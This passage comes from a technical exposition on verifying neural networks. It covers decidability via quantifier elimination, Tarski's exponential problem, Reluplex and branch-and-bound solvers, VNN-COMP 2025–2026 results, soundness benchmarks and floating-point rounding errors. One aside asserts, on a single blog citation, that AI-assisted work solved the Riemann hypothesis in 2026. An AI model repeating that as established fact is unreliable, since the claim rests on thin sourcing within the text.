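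together with the original limits on x₂. Now we do the same for x₂. The pair that matters is the lower bound 1 − ε and the upper bound (1 + ε)/3, which gives ε ≥ 1/2. If only the first ReLU is active, the score is x₁ + x₂, which is positive, so there is no counterexample. If the first ReLU is inactive, x₁ + x₂ is at most 0, and the square contains such a point only when ε is at least 1. Counterexamples therefore exist exactly when ε ≥ 1/2.

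Each step replaces m lower bounds and n upper bounds with m × n new inequalities. If 20 inequalities split evenly into lower and upper bounds, one step produces 100, the next can produce 2,500 and the one after that over 1.5 million, although many of them are redundant. A network with k ReLUs also has up to 2ᵏ cases. Decidability guarantees only that the procedure eventually stops, which could take longer than a human lifetime.

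### What alternating quantifiers cost

A local robustness query has only existential quantifiers, so a solver can search for values of all the variables together without eliminating any. This problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, and practical solvers are designed for it. But the loan property from the section on comparing inputs has the form ∀x ∃x′, so we need to know which applicants x have a suitable x′ before we can handle ∀x.

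With both inputs between 0 and 1, the small network approves an applicant exactly when 3x₂ > x₁. The best change of size r raises x₂ by r and lowers x₁ by r. Eliminating x′ therefore leaves the condition 3x₂ + 4r > x₁, for any r ≥ 0. (If the best change would leave the permitted range, a smaller one already suffices, and the condition is true there too.) The property is now

∀x (3x₂ ≤ x₁ ⇒ 3x₂ + 4r > x₁).

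The property's negation requires some x with x₁ ≥ 3x₂ + 4r. Since x₁ is at most 1 and x₂ is at least 0, eliminating both gives r ≤ 1/4, so the property holds for r > 1/4, as before.

In larger problems, the negation between the two eliminations takes a lot of computation. Eliminating existential quantifiers produces a disjunction of cases, each a conjunction of inequalities. Negating it produces a conjunction of disjunctions, which we have to expand into separate cases before the next elimination. Ten cases with ten inequalities each can become 10¹⁰ cases. A better algorithm cannot remove the problem entirely, because general quantifier elimination has a doubly exponential lower bound even for linear formulas (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012, *δ-Decidability over the Reals*). In the worst case, the running time grows roughly like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, where n is the length of the formula.

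### Polynomial activations

Some networks use a polynomial such as z² as the activation function, which requires multiplying variables together. An ℓ2 limit on the size of a change also requires squares. These problems can be stated in the theory of the real field, which has addition, multiplication and ordering. Alfred Tarski proved this theory decidable, again by quantifier elimination.

For example, ∃x (x² + bx + c = 0) is equivalent to b² ≥ 4c, the condition for a quadratic equation to have a real solution. Elimination is possible in general because a non-zero polynomial in one variable has finitely many roots and keeps the same sign between neighbouring roots. We can therefore decide whether some x satisfies a set of polynomial conditions by checking each root and one point in each interval the roots separate. The full procedure does this even when the coefficients depend on other variables.

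Suppose a network computes 2 − x² and answers A if the result is positive. For ε ≥ 0, it is locally robust at 0 exactly when ε² < 2, so the threshold is the irrational number √2. In linear arithmetic with rational constants, a satisfiable query always has a rational solution. If the query can multiply variables, it may have only irrational solutions, as x² = 2 does, and the solver has to handle these numbers exactly, for instance by storing √2 as "the positive root of x² − 2".

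The doubly exponential lower bound also applies to the real field, because it includes linear arithmetic. Gao and colleagues consider this complexity one reason for the wide gap between what decision procedures can do and what practical problems require. The more fundamental reason, in their view, is that many problems involve functions that are not polynomials.

### Sigmoid, tanh and the exponential function

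The sigmoid function σ(x) = eˣ/(eˣ + 1) and the hyperbolic tangent tanh(x) = (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/(eˣ + e⁻ˣ) contain the exponential function. Tarski asked whether the theory of the real field remains decidable when we add this function, a question now known as Tarski's exponential function problem.

Adding the sine function to real arithmetic makes it undecidable. With sine, a formula can define π as the number between 3 and 4 whose sine is 0, and then define the integers as the numbers x for which sin(πx) = 0. Whether a polynomial equation has an integer solution can then be written as an existential sentence about real numbers, and no algorithm can decide this for every polynomial equation.

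This trick does not work with the exponential function. As Berarducci and Gallinaro (2026) explain in *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field*, quantifier elimination fails, but Alex Wilkie proved in 1996 that every formula is equivalent to one with only existential quantifiers. It follows that any set of real numbers a formula can define is a finite union of intervals and single points, so no formula can define the set of integers.

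The remaining difficulty is recognising when two numbers are exactly equal. Suppose we want to know whether the lowest score of a sigmoid network in some region is above 0. Calculating enough digits will show the score's sign unless it is exactly 0, in which case we could calculate forever without finding out.

Number theory sometimes rules out a tie between a network's highest score and the threshold. The small network in the section on comparing inputs had more than 75% confidence in class A exactly when its score was above ln 3. The highest score of a ReLU network over a box with rational limits is rational and ln 3 is irrational, so they can't be equal. Computing enough digits of ln 3 therefore always shows which is larger.

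Schanuel's conjecture would provide such a guarantee much more generally. Its version for real numbers concerns n numbers that are linearly independent over the rationals, meaning that no combination of them with rational coefficients equals 0 unless all the coefficients are 0. It states that at least n of these numbers and their exponentials are algebraically independent, meaning that they satisfy no polynomial equation with rational coefficients except the trivial 0 = 0. For example, 1 and e are linearly independent and their exponentials are e and eᵉ, so the conjecture implies that e and eᵉ are algebraically independent.

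In 1996 Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved that if the real version of Schanuel's conjecture is true, the theory of the real numbers with exponentiation is decidable, which would answer Tarski's problem positively. They showed that the conjecture yields an algorithm for testing whether a polynomial equation in x₁, …, xₙ and exp(x₁), …, exp(xₙ) has a real solution, and that such an algorithm is enough to decide the whole theory.

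Berarducci and Gallinaro give a new proof that leads to a simple but impractically slow procedure. Their axioms are the usual laws of an ordered field, the facts that exp(0) = 1 and that exp is its own derivative, and the rule that every non-empty set a formula can define has a least upper bound if it has any upper bound. Assuming the conjecture, these axioms prove or refute every sentence, so we can go through all possible proofs until we reach a proof of the sentence or of its negation.

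All these axioms are true of the real exponential function, so any answer this search finds is correct even if Schanuel's conjecture is false. The conjecture is needed only to guarantee that the search ends. Karimov et al. make the same point about a procedure for comparing expressions that contain logarithms.

Macintyre and Wilkie also proved that the theory is decidable *only* if a weaker form of Schanuel's conjecture is true. Finding a decision procedure would therefore also prove a new theorem in number theory.

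Both problems still seemed to be open in late 2026, although AI systems and mathematicians working with them had solved dozens of other open problems in the preceding months, including the Riemann hypothesis (djbinder, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, 2026). In November, D'Aquino and Eterović still had to assume Schanuel's conjecture in *Revisiting the conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel* (2026), and Litt remarked in *Irrationality and Differential Equations* (2026) that even very basic questions in this area of number theory seem far from being answered.

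### What the equivalence theorem covers

Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, connected Tarski's problem to neural networks. They considered networks that may use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and the less common NLReLU(x) = ln(ReLU(x) + 1), and defined verification as deciding any quantifier-free formula built from linear conditions and these activation functions. They proved that verifying these networks is decidable if and only if the theory of the real field with the exponential function is decidable.

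One direction is straightforward. We translate a query about a network into the language of the exponential function by replacing each y = σ(x) with (eˣ + 1)·y = eˣ and treating the other functions similarly. A decision procedure for the exponential theory then decides the query.

For the converse, they assume that we have a verifier that always answers correctly, and show how to use it to decide any sentence about the exponential function. By another result of Macintyre and Wilkie, it is enough to handle existential formulas with addition, multiplication and the function exp(1/(1 + x²)). The verifier's language has neither multiplication of variables nor this function, so Isac and colleagues construct both from the natural logarithm. For x ≥ 1, ln x is NLReLU(x − 1). For x between 0 and 1, they use the identity

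ln x = σ⁻¹(x) − 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x).

A formula can express an inverse such as a = σ⁻¹(x) by stating x = σ(a). Once logarithms are available, it can express c = a·b as ln c = ln a + ln b for positive numbers and treat zero and negative numbers as separate cases. Similarly, y = exp(1/(1 + x²)) becomes (1 + x²)·ln y = 1.

The theorem shows that settling whether verification of these networks is decidable would settle Tarski's problem, but not that verification is undecidable. For networks that use only sigmoid or tanh, we know only that verification is decidable if the exponential theory is, because the proof of the converse needs NLReLU. Isac and colleagues also cite earlier work showing, without relying on any conjecture, that verification is decidable for sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer.

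### Deciding up to a small error

Gao and colleagues avoid the problem of exact ties by allowing a small error δ. Their method works for every computable function, meaning one that a program can calculate to any required precision. These include exp, sine and the absolute value, and therefore ReLU, because ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2. The sentence must be bounded, which means every quantifier ranges over a closed interval.

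For an existential query, the δ-weakening relaxes each inequality by δ, so that s ≤ 0 becomes s ≤ δ. A δ-decision procedure always stops with one of two answers. *Unsat* has its usual meaning: the original query has no solution. *δ-sat* means that the weakened query has a solution, though the original may not. If the original query is unsatisfiable but the weakened one is satisfiable, both answers are correct and the procedure may return either. For the small network at (1, 1), with δ = 0.1 and the score s written out as a single expression, the permitted answers are:

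| ε | Lowest score | Permitted answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | *unsat* |
| 0.49 | 0.04 | *unsat* or *δ-sat* |
| 0.5 | 0 | *δ-sat* |
| 0.6 | −0.4 | *δ-sat* |

An *unsat* answer proves robustness exactly, but a *δ-sat* answer shows only that the network is either not robust or within δ of failing. A smaller δ narrows the range of undecided cases but usually requires more computation.

To see why such a procedure exists, we can build one for ε = 0.4 and δ = 0.1. We divide the square into 32 × 32 equal cells and calculate the score at the centre of each. Every point is within 0.0125 of some centre, and the score changes by at most four times the distance, so the score at each point is within 0.05 of the score at that centre. If all 1,024 scores are above 0.05, every score in the square is positive, and the answer is *unsat*. Otherwise, some centre has a score of at most 0.05, which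 is less than δ, so *δ-sat* is correct. Here the lowest score at a centre is 0.45, so the answer is *unsat*. If we can only approximate a function's values, we reserve part of the tolerance for calculation error.

This argument needs the tolerance because a score of exactly 0 might otherwise force us to refine the grid forever, and it needs the bounds because an unbounded region might require infinitely many cells. For any computable function on a bounded closed region, a program can calculate a grid spacing that keeps the error below any chosen limit. Gao and colleagues prove that the general problem is undecidable if we drop either condition.

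Bounded sentences with alternating quantifiers are also δ-decidable, so the method could handle the loan property for a sigmoid network. The δ-decision problem for existential sentences is NP-complete, even when they contain exp and sine. Each alternation raises the complexity by one level of the polynomial hierarchy. This is a sequence of complexity classes that starts with NP, and most researchers believe each level is strictly harder than the one before.

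Practical solvers don't use a uniform grid, because dividing each of 784 inputs into 32 cells would produce 32⁷⁸⁴ cells. *Descriptive Control Theory* (2014) describes dReal, a solver for existential formulas that combines logical and numerical methods and produces a proof that users can check.

The meaning of δ depends on how we write the query. If we declare h₁ and h₂ as separate variables, as in the earlier scripts, the weakening also relaxes the equations that define them, so each may be off by up to δ. At the corner (1.4, 0.6), the true values are h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 0.8, which give a score of 0.4. With δ = 0.1, the solver may use 1.9 and 0.9 instead, which give a score of 0.1 and satisfy the weakened query. It may then answer *δ-sat* for ε = 0.4, although *unsat* is the only permitted answer when the score is written as a single expression. In a deep network, these errors can grow from layer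 to layer, so a *δ-sat* answer may depend on values that differ by more than δ from any the network can produce. Running the network on the reported input shows whether it is a real counterexample.

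## How solvers decide the sentence for ReLU networks

The elimination in the previous section went through every case, which is infeasible for the collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues verified because each has 300 ReLUs. Practical solvers work with the same cases but try to examine only a tiny fraction of them.

### Linear equations and two phases

For each hidden node, we can create two variables, z for the weighted sum going into the ReLU and h for the value coming out. In the small network, z₁ = x₁ + x₂, z₂ = x₁ − x₂ and s = h₁ − 2·h₂. These equations, the limits on x₁ and x₂, and the negated postcondition s ≤ 0 are all linear. The only nonlinear constraints are h₁ = ReLU(z₁) and h₂ = ReLU(z₂), and each is a choice between an active phase (z ≥ 0 and h = z) and an inactive phase (z ≤ 0 and h = 0).

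Once we choose a phase for every ReLU, a linear programming algorithm can, in polynomial time, find a solution or show that none exists. The number of possible choices makes the problem slow to solve, so solvers first try to avoid choosing.

The method that takes the least computation is interval arithmetic, which computes a lower and upper bound for each variable from those of the previous layer. At ε = 0.2 around (1, 1), both inputs lie between 0.8 and 1.2. Then z₁ lies between 1.6 and 2.4, so the first ReLU is always active and h₁ has the same range. z₂ lies between −0.4 and 0.4, so h₂ lies between 0 and 0.4. The score is therefore at least 1.6 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. This contradicts s ≤ 0, so the solver can return *unsat* without search.

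At ε = 0.4, the same calculation gives h₁ ≥ 1.2 and h₂ ≤ 0.8, so s ≥ −0.4, which neither proves nor disproves robustness. The bound is too low because it combines values from different inputs. The sum x₁ + x₂ is lowest at (0.6, 0.6), while x₁ − x₂ is highest at (1.4, 0.6). In general, the interval bound is s ≥ 2 − 6ε, which proves robustness only for ε < 1/3, the same limit as the earlier crude Lipschitz estimate.

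The solver now has to split. The first ReLU is still always active, because z₁ is at least 1.2, so only the second needs two branches:

- If it is active, h₂ = x₁ − x₂ and the score is 3x₂ − x₁, which is at least 3 × 0.6 − 1.4 = 0.4.
- If it is inactive, h₂ = 0 and the score is x₁ + x₂, which is at least 1.2.

Both branches contradict s ≤ 0, so the solver returns *unsat* after one split. At ε = 0.6, the active branch contains the counterexample (1.6, 0.4), so the solver stops and returns *sat*.

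For a larger network, the solver repeats three steps on each open branch:

1. Tighten the bounds on all variables. If they contradict each other, close the branch.
2. Solve the linear part, with looser conditions in place of the undecided ReLUs. If there is no solution, close the branch. If the solution happens to satisfy every ReLU exactly, return it as a counterexample.
3. Otherwise, choose an undecided ReLU and create one branch for each phase.

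If every branch ends in a contradiction, the answer is *unsat*. The search must end because each split decides one more ReLU, and a branch with no undecided ReLUs is an ordinary linear problem.

### Reluplex

The obvious way to use an SMT solver is to write each ReLU as a disjunction of its two phases and let the solver enumerate them. In 2017, Katz and colleagues tried this on eight easy satisfiable queries about two collision-avoidance networks, with a four-hour limit per query. CVC4 and Z3 solved none, while Yices and MathSat solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three. Their own solver, Reluplex, solved all eight in at most 93 seconds each.

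Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems. Simplex gives every variable a value so that all the equations hold, although some values may be out of bounds. It repeatedly picks an out-of-bounds variable and moves it back, adjusting others to keep the equations true. If no adjustment can bring the variable closer to its bounds, the problem has no solution. Reluplex also lets h differ from ReLU(z) temporarily and repairs these mismatches in the same way. It splits only on ReLUs that need repeated repair.

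We can follow this on the small network at ε = 0.6, leaving out bound tightening. All variables start at 0, and Reluplex first moves x₁ and x₂ to 0.4, their lowest permitted value. This makes z₁ = 0.8 while h₁ is still 0, so Reluplex sets h₁ to 0.8. The score then rises to 0.8, above its limit of 0, so Reluplex raises h₂ to 0.4 to bring it back to 0. But z₂ is still 0, so Reluplex raises x₁ to 0.8 to make z₂ equal to 0.4. That also raises z₁ to 1.2, which no longer matches h₁, and the cycle starts again. In successive rounds x₁ is 0.8, 1, 1.1 and 1.15, approaching 1.2 without reaching it.

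To prevent such endless loops, the implementation counted the repairs to each ReLU and split on a ReLU when its count reached 5. In the branch where the second ReLU is active, the score is 3x₂ − x₁, and simplex can go directly to (1.2, 0.4), where the score is 0 and the class is B.

The main experiment used all 45 collision-avoidance networks, which have six hidden layers and take inputs such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. Some of the results were:

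| Property | Result | Total time | Splits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | proved for 41 networks, timeout for 4 | 394,517 s | 1,522,384 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (first of two versions) | proved for 42 networks | 28,156 s | 52,080 |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | proved for 1 network | 19,355 s | 58,914 |
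| If vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | counterexample for 1 network | 40,102 s | 116,697 |

The proofs in the first row took an average of 2.7 hours each. They needed about 37,000 splits per network, compared with 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of phases. Katz and colleagues found that after Reluplex had split on about 10% of the ReLUs, bound tightening often determined the phases of all the others.

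A larger region can take much longer to verify because it leaves more ReLUs undecided. At one of the five inputs tested for local robustness, the proof took 6 seconds for ε = 0.01 and 14,560 seconds, about four hours, for ε = 0.1.

### NP-completeness and its corrected proof

Katz and colleagues also argued that deciding such queries is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has short evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would give one for every problem in NP. Katz and colleagues' conclusion was right, but Sälzer and Lange found errors in both halves of their proof and corrected them in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021). They published an extended version as *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022).

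The first half of the NP-completeness proof shows that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues used the counterexample as evidence, since running the network on it checks whether it is valid. But they did not show that a satisfiable query always has a counterexample with a polynomial number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use the phases of the ReLUs as evidence. Given the phases, linear programming can determine in polynomial time whether a matching counterexample exists. A standard result about linear programs with rational coefficients guarantees that any such program with a solution has one of polynomial size, which fills the gap in the original argument. Their proof also shows that verification takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs is bounded by a constant, because a solver can then try every combination of phases.

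The second half has to show that the problem is at least as hard as any other in NP. Katz and colleagues did this by translating 3-SAT into a network. 3-SAT is the problem of whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, with clauses such as "p or q or not r". With 1 for true and 0 for false, 1 − x computes "not x". The expression 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) is 1 if at least one of a, b and c is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The network adds up the results for all the clauses, and the query is whether the total can equal the number of clauses.

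But a network's inputs can also be fractions, so the translation must exclude them. The constraint in the original proof was meant to force x to be within t of 0 or 1, for a small number t, by requiring ReLU(t − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + t) to be between 0 and t. But x = 1/2 also passes, because both terms are then 0. If every variable is 1/2, every clause comes out as 1, since three halves add up to more than 1, so the query is satisfiable even for a contradictory list of clauses. Sälzer and Lange instead require ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) to equal 1/2. The left side is the distance from x to 1/2, so between 0 and 1 only the two endpoints satisfy this.

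They also prove that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights and biases are limited to zero, one negative value and one positive value. These restrictions do not remove the hard cases, so progress has come from solving typical queries faster.

### Bound propagation with branch and bound

The strongest current verifiers use straight-line bounds instead of intervals. If z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the graph of ReLU lies on or below the straight line that joins its two endpoints:

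ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

At ε = 0.4 around (1, 1), z₂ lies between −0.8 and 0.8, so h₂ ≤ 0.5·z₂ + 0.4. Substituting this into the score gives

s ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − 2·(0.5·(x₁ − x₂) + 0.4) = 2x₂ − 0.8 ≥ 0.4.

This proves the property without a split, and 0.4 is the exact minimum. It works because the bound is still a formula in x₁ and x₂, so the two occurrences of x₁ can cancel, whereas interval arithmetic keeps only numbers.

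Linear bounds are not always tight enough to prove robustness. Around the input (0.4, 1), with ε = 0.6, x₁ lies between −0.2 and 1 and x₂ between 0.4 and 1.6. The line for the second ReLU is then 0.25·z₂ + 0.45, which gives s ≥ 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.9 ≥ −0.4. If we split on that ReLU, the active branch gives 3x₂ − x₁ ≥ 0.2 and the inactive branch gives x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0.2, so the network is robust throughout this region.

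Branch and bound combines splitting with linear bounds. The verifier computes a linear bound for the whole region. If the bound is too low to prove the property, it splits the region, computes new bounds for both branches and discards each branch whose bound proves the property. In a deep network, the calculation starts at the output and works back one layer at a time, replacing each h by a linear bound in z, until only the inputs remain. Most of this is matrix multiplication, which a graphics processor can do for many branches at once.

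α,β-CROWN, the winner of both the 2025 and 2026 competitions, works this way. Its name refers to two refinements. When the calculation needs a lower bound on an undecided ReLU, any line α·z with α between 0 and 1 is valid, and the program adjusts these slopes to improve the final bound. The β values let it use the split conditions. In the branch where x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, for example, s is at least s − β·(x₁ − x₂) for any β ≥ 0, and a good choice of β can make the right-hand side easier to bound.

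For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN can also use mixed-integer programming, with an integer variable p for the phase of each undecided ReLU. The ReLU is active when p = 1 and inactive when p = 0. The conditions are h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·p and h ≤ z − l·(1 − p). If p can be any number between 0 and 1, the best upper bound on h is the straight line again.

NeuralSAT keeps more of the structure of an SMT solver. It uses bounds to refute branches, and when it refutes one, it identifies which splits caused the contradiction. Reluplex already did some of this analysis. If a contradiction found after eight nested splits follows from the first five, the solver can undo the last three at once. NeuralSAT also learns a new clause from each conflict, such as "ReLU 12 and ReLU 40 are not both active", which rules out the same combination in other parts of the search.

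Marabou is the successor to Reluplex. Version 2.0, from 2024, combines simplex and splitting with bound propagation and handles many activation functions besides ReLU. It did not compete in 2025 or 2026. Reluplex also has newer extensions, such as *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), a framework for convolutional networks.

### What verifiers can solve

In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) rank α,β-CROWN first, followed by NeuralSAT and PyRAT. That year, α,β-CROWN's developers added a method for discarding parts of a branch that cannot contain a counterexample, which they say more than halved the running time on one family of control problems.

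The 2026 competition had thirteen tools and 3,373 instances in its main track. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, credit α,β-CROWN with 3,164 correct answers, or 94%. It gave one wrong answer and left 208 instances unsolved. Its results on some of the benchmarks were:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
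| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, binarised networks | 0.9–1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The overall figure of 94% is inflated because almost a third of the instances come from sentence classification, which uses tiny networks. The collision-avoidance benchmark uses the 45 networks and ten properties from the Reluplex experiments. Three tools solved all 186 instances within the limit of 116 seconds per instance, although they had graphics processors and drew on nine more years of research than Reluplex.

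A network's parameter count is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG16 but left 77 of 200 properties unsolved for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Some of the VGG16 properties allow only a single pixel to change, which leaves few ReLUs undecided, and transformers contain operations such as softmax that are harder to bound. VGG16 is itself far smaller than current large language models.

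Difficulty also depends on how the network is written. ReluSplitter, the tool behind one benchmark, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify. For example, if z is always positive, ReLU(z) equals t + ReLU(z − t) − ReLU(t − z) for any t. The original ReLU needs no split, but both new ones do if t is within the range of z.

The results of SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entrant, indicate roughly how much splitting helps. It searches for counterexamples and then computes linear bounds once, with no branching. It proved 544 properties, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN, though it also ran without a graphics processor. It found 1,007 counterexamples, much closer to α,β-CROWN's 1,182, because a quick search guided by the network's gradients finds most of them.

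Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, tested how often verification runs out of time on networks trained to be easy to certify. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 robustness properties. The worst network classified 85.4% of its test images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 60.3%, but verification timed out on another 14.3%. The share of images it classifies both correctly and robustly is therefore between 60.3% and 74.6%.

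Vibecheck came second, with 3,108 correct answers and no recorded errors. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool.

### Evidence for an *unsat* answer

Anyone can check a *sat* answer by running the network on the counterexample. An *unsat* answer comes with no comparable evidence. The problem is NP-complete, so if every *unsat* answer had short evidence that a program could check quickly, NP would equal coNP, which most researchers consider unlikely.

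The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. A tool that reports a violation has to supply a valid counterexample, but one that reports *unsat* supplies no proof. Unless the organisers know the right answer in advance, a tool loses points for a false *unsat* only if another tool finds a counterexample.

The vision transformers show the weakness of this arrangement. In 2026 the tool ACT reported all 200 instances as proved, while α,β-CROWN, the next best, proved 123. No tool found a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. It may have been right, but it also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. In 2023 Marabou also reported 100% on a transformer benchmark where nobody could find a counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) recounts that this result later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external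 solver Marabou used.

One remedy is to test verifiers on queries with known answers. The competition's SAT ReLU benchmark turns 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable logical formulas into networks, using the same idea as the NP-hardness proof. In 2026, four tools solved all 100, while SuperSimple gave 14 wrong answers.

Zhou and colleagues instead plant counterexamples in trained networks. These must be hard to find, because verifiers usually run a quick attack first, and if it succeeds, the code that produces proofs never runs. For each chosen image, they pick a random changed version within ε and a wrong class. They then train the network towards two conflicting goals: giving the planted input the wrong class by only a small margin, and correctly classifying the changed images that an attack finds during training. They keep attacks from recent rounds in the training data, because otherwise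 fixing one weakness tends to reopen another. Finally, they discard every planted input that a stronger attack can find or that the network classifies correctly.

The resulting benchmark has 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples. Any verifier that returns *unsat* for one of these instances has a bug, and the benchmark exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou. In the 2026 competition, NeuralSAT received eight penalties on a new version of the benchmark, and α,β-CROWN received one even though its team had proposed that version. Passing the benchmark is only limited evidence of soundness, since a bug may affect only kinds of network that the benchmark does not contain.

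A proof certificate gives evidence for an individual answer. For the small network at ε = 0.4, it could record the split on the second ReLU and a few multipliers for each branch. In the active branch, adding 3 times x₂ ≥ 0.6 to −x₁ ≥ −1.4 gives 3x₂ − x₁ ≥ 0.4, which contradicts s ≤ 0. In the inactive branch, adding x₁ ≥ 0.6 and x₂ ≥ 0.6 gives x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.2, again a contradiction. The same sum shows that the first ReLU is active throughout.

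By Farkas' lemma, such multipliers exist for every unsatisfiable set of linear inequalities. A separate program can check them with exact fractions and confirm that the branches cover every case. This checker can be much simpler than the solver, and it doesn't depend on how the solver found the multipliers. The solver can therefore search with fast floating-point arithmetic, and the check will catch any rounding error that invalidates the proof. Reluplex also used floating-point arithmetic, but it didn't guarantee soundness.

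Certificates can be very large. With 37,000 splits, the average for the first property in the Reluplex table, a certificate needs more than 37,000 refutations, one for each branch. The checker also depends on starting from the right inequalities, so it can miss an error in translating the network file.

In 2022, Omri Isac and others published a method that makes Marabou produce certificates of this kind. Zhou and colleagues point out that the method is tied to Marabou and cannot check most other verifiers' answers. Ladner and colleagues say that a longer-term goal for the competition is to require proofs for *unsat* answers.

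## When a proof over the reals fails for the deployed network

A certificate that passes a check with exact fractions settles whether the property holds for the real-arithmetic network, the function that the weights define over the real numbers. The deployed network, the function that the software and hardware compute, has the same weights but can give some inputs a different class, because the chip can round sums that the proof treats as exact.

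### Addition on a chip

Over the reals, a + b is the exact sum, but a chip has to fit the result into a fixed number of bits. A floating-point number is a whole number, the significand, multiplied by a power of two. Double precision (float64) has 53 bits for the significand and single precision (float32) has 24. After each operation, the processor normally rounds the exact result to the nearest number in the format. If two are equally near, it rounds to the one with the even significand.

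Float64 therefore contains every whole number up to 2⁵³, but only the even ones between 2⁵³ and 2⁵⁴. The exact sum 2⁵³ + 1 lies halfway between 2⁵³ and 2⁵³ + 2, and the tie rule picks 2⁵³. The 1 is now lost, and subtracting 2⁵³ leaves 0. If the processor subtracts before it adds the 1, nothing needs rounding and the result is 1. Float32 runs out of odd numbers much earlier, at 2²⁴ = 16,777,216, so there the format alone can change the result:

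| Calculation | Format | First step, exact | First step, stored | Final result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ | float64 | 2⁵³ + 1 | 2⁵³ | 0 |
| (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 | float64 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ | float32 | 2²⁴ + 1 | 2²⁴ | 0 |
| (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ | float64 | 2²⁴ + 1 | 2²⁴ + 1 | 1 |

Over the reals, all four results are 1 because the grouping of the terms doesn't matter. This property, called associativity, doesn't hold for floating-point addition.

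Rounding also produces jumps in the output. Suppose float32 code computes (2²⁴ + x) − 2²⁴. For x = 1 the result is 0, as in the table. For the next float32 number, 1 + 2⁻²³, the sum is just over halfway from 2²⁴ to 2²⁴ + 2, so it rounds up and the result is 2. Changing the input by about 10⁻⁷ has changed the output by 2.

### A correct proof about the small network

A proof can fail even when the numbers are small. The small network from earlier sections computes s = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and answers A if s is positive. Let u = 2⁻²⁵ (about 3 × 10⁻⁸), let ε = 1/8, and let the reference input be x₀ = (29,360,132u, 15,379,117u), which is roughly (0.875, 0.458). Float32 can store both coordinates exactly.

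Throughout the square around x₀, both ReLUs are active and s = 3x₂ − x₁. The lowest score is at the corner where x₁ = 33,554,436u and x₂ = 11,184,813u, and it is exactly 3u. Since 3u is positive, the network is locally robust at x₀ over the reals, and an exact solver correctly returns *unsat*. At the same corner, float32 code does the following:

1. The sum x₁ + x₂ is 44,739,249u. Between 1 and 2, float32 numbers are 4u apart, so h₁ becomes 44,739,248u.
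2. The difference x₁ − x₂ is 22,369,623u. Between 1/2 and 1, float32 numbers are 2u apart, so this is a tie, and h₂ becomes 22,369,624u.
3. Twice h₂ is 44,739,248u, the same as h₁. The score is 0 and the answer is B.

So the sentence is true and the deployed network is not robust. In float64 the calculation involves no rounding, and the answer is A.

For inputs of this size, rounding can change h₁ by at most 2u and h₂ by at most u, so it can change the score by at most 4u, about 10⁻⁷. The proof can fail only if the lowest real score in the square is no more than 4u, so this example took some care to find. With ε = 0.12 instead of 0.125, the lowest score would be 0.02, more than 100,000 times the largest possible error. Larger networks add up many more terms, so their errors can be larger, but a proof can still fail only if a real score comes within rounding error of the boundary.

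### Rounding in the verifier and rounding in the network

Murray points out that rounding affects certification through both the network's execution and the verifier's calculation. The small network illustrates the first. For the second, suppose a verifier needs a lower bound on (x − 2⁵³) + 2⁵³ for all x ≥ −1. The true minimum is −1. In float64, −1 − 2⁵³ rounds to −2⁵³, and adding 2⁵³ gives 0. The verifier would conclude that the value never drops below 0, which is false even for the real-arithmetic network.

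The usual protection is outward rounding, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The first step then gives −2⁵³ − 2, and the final bound is −2, which is lower than necessary but correct.

Such errors have occurred in practice. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined the program that Leino and colleagues published for their Lipschitz check. For models with very small weights, rounding made the program compute a Lipschitz constant of 0. This implies that no change to the input can affect the output, so the check would certify almost anything at any radius.

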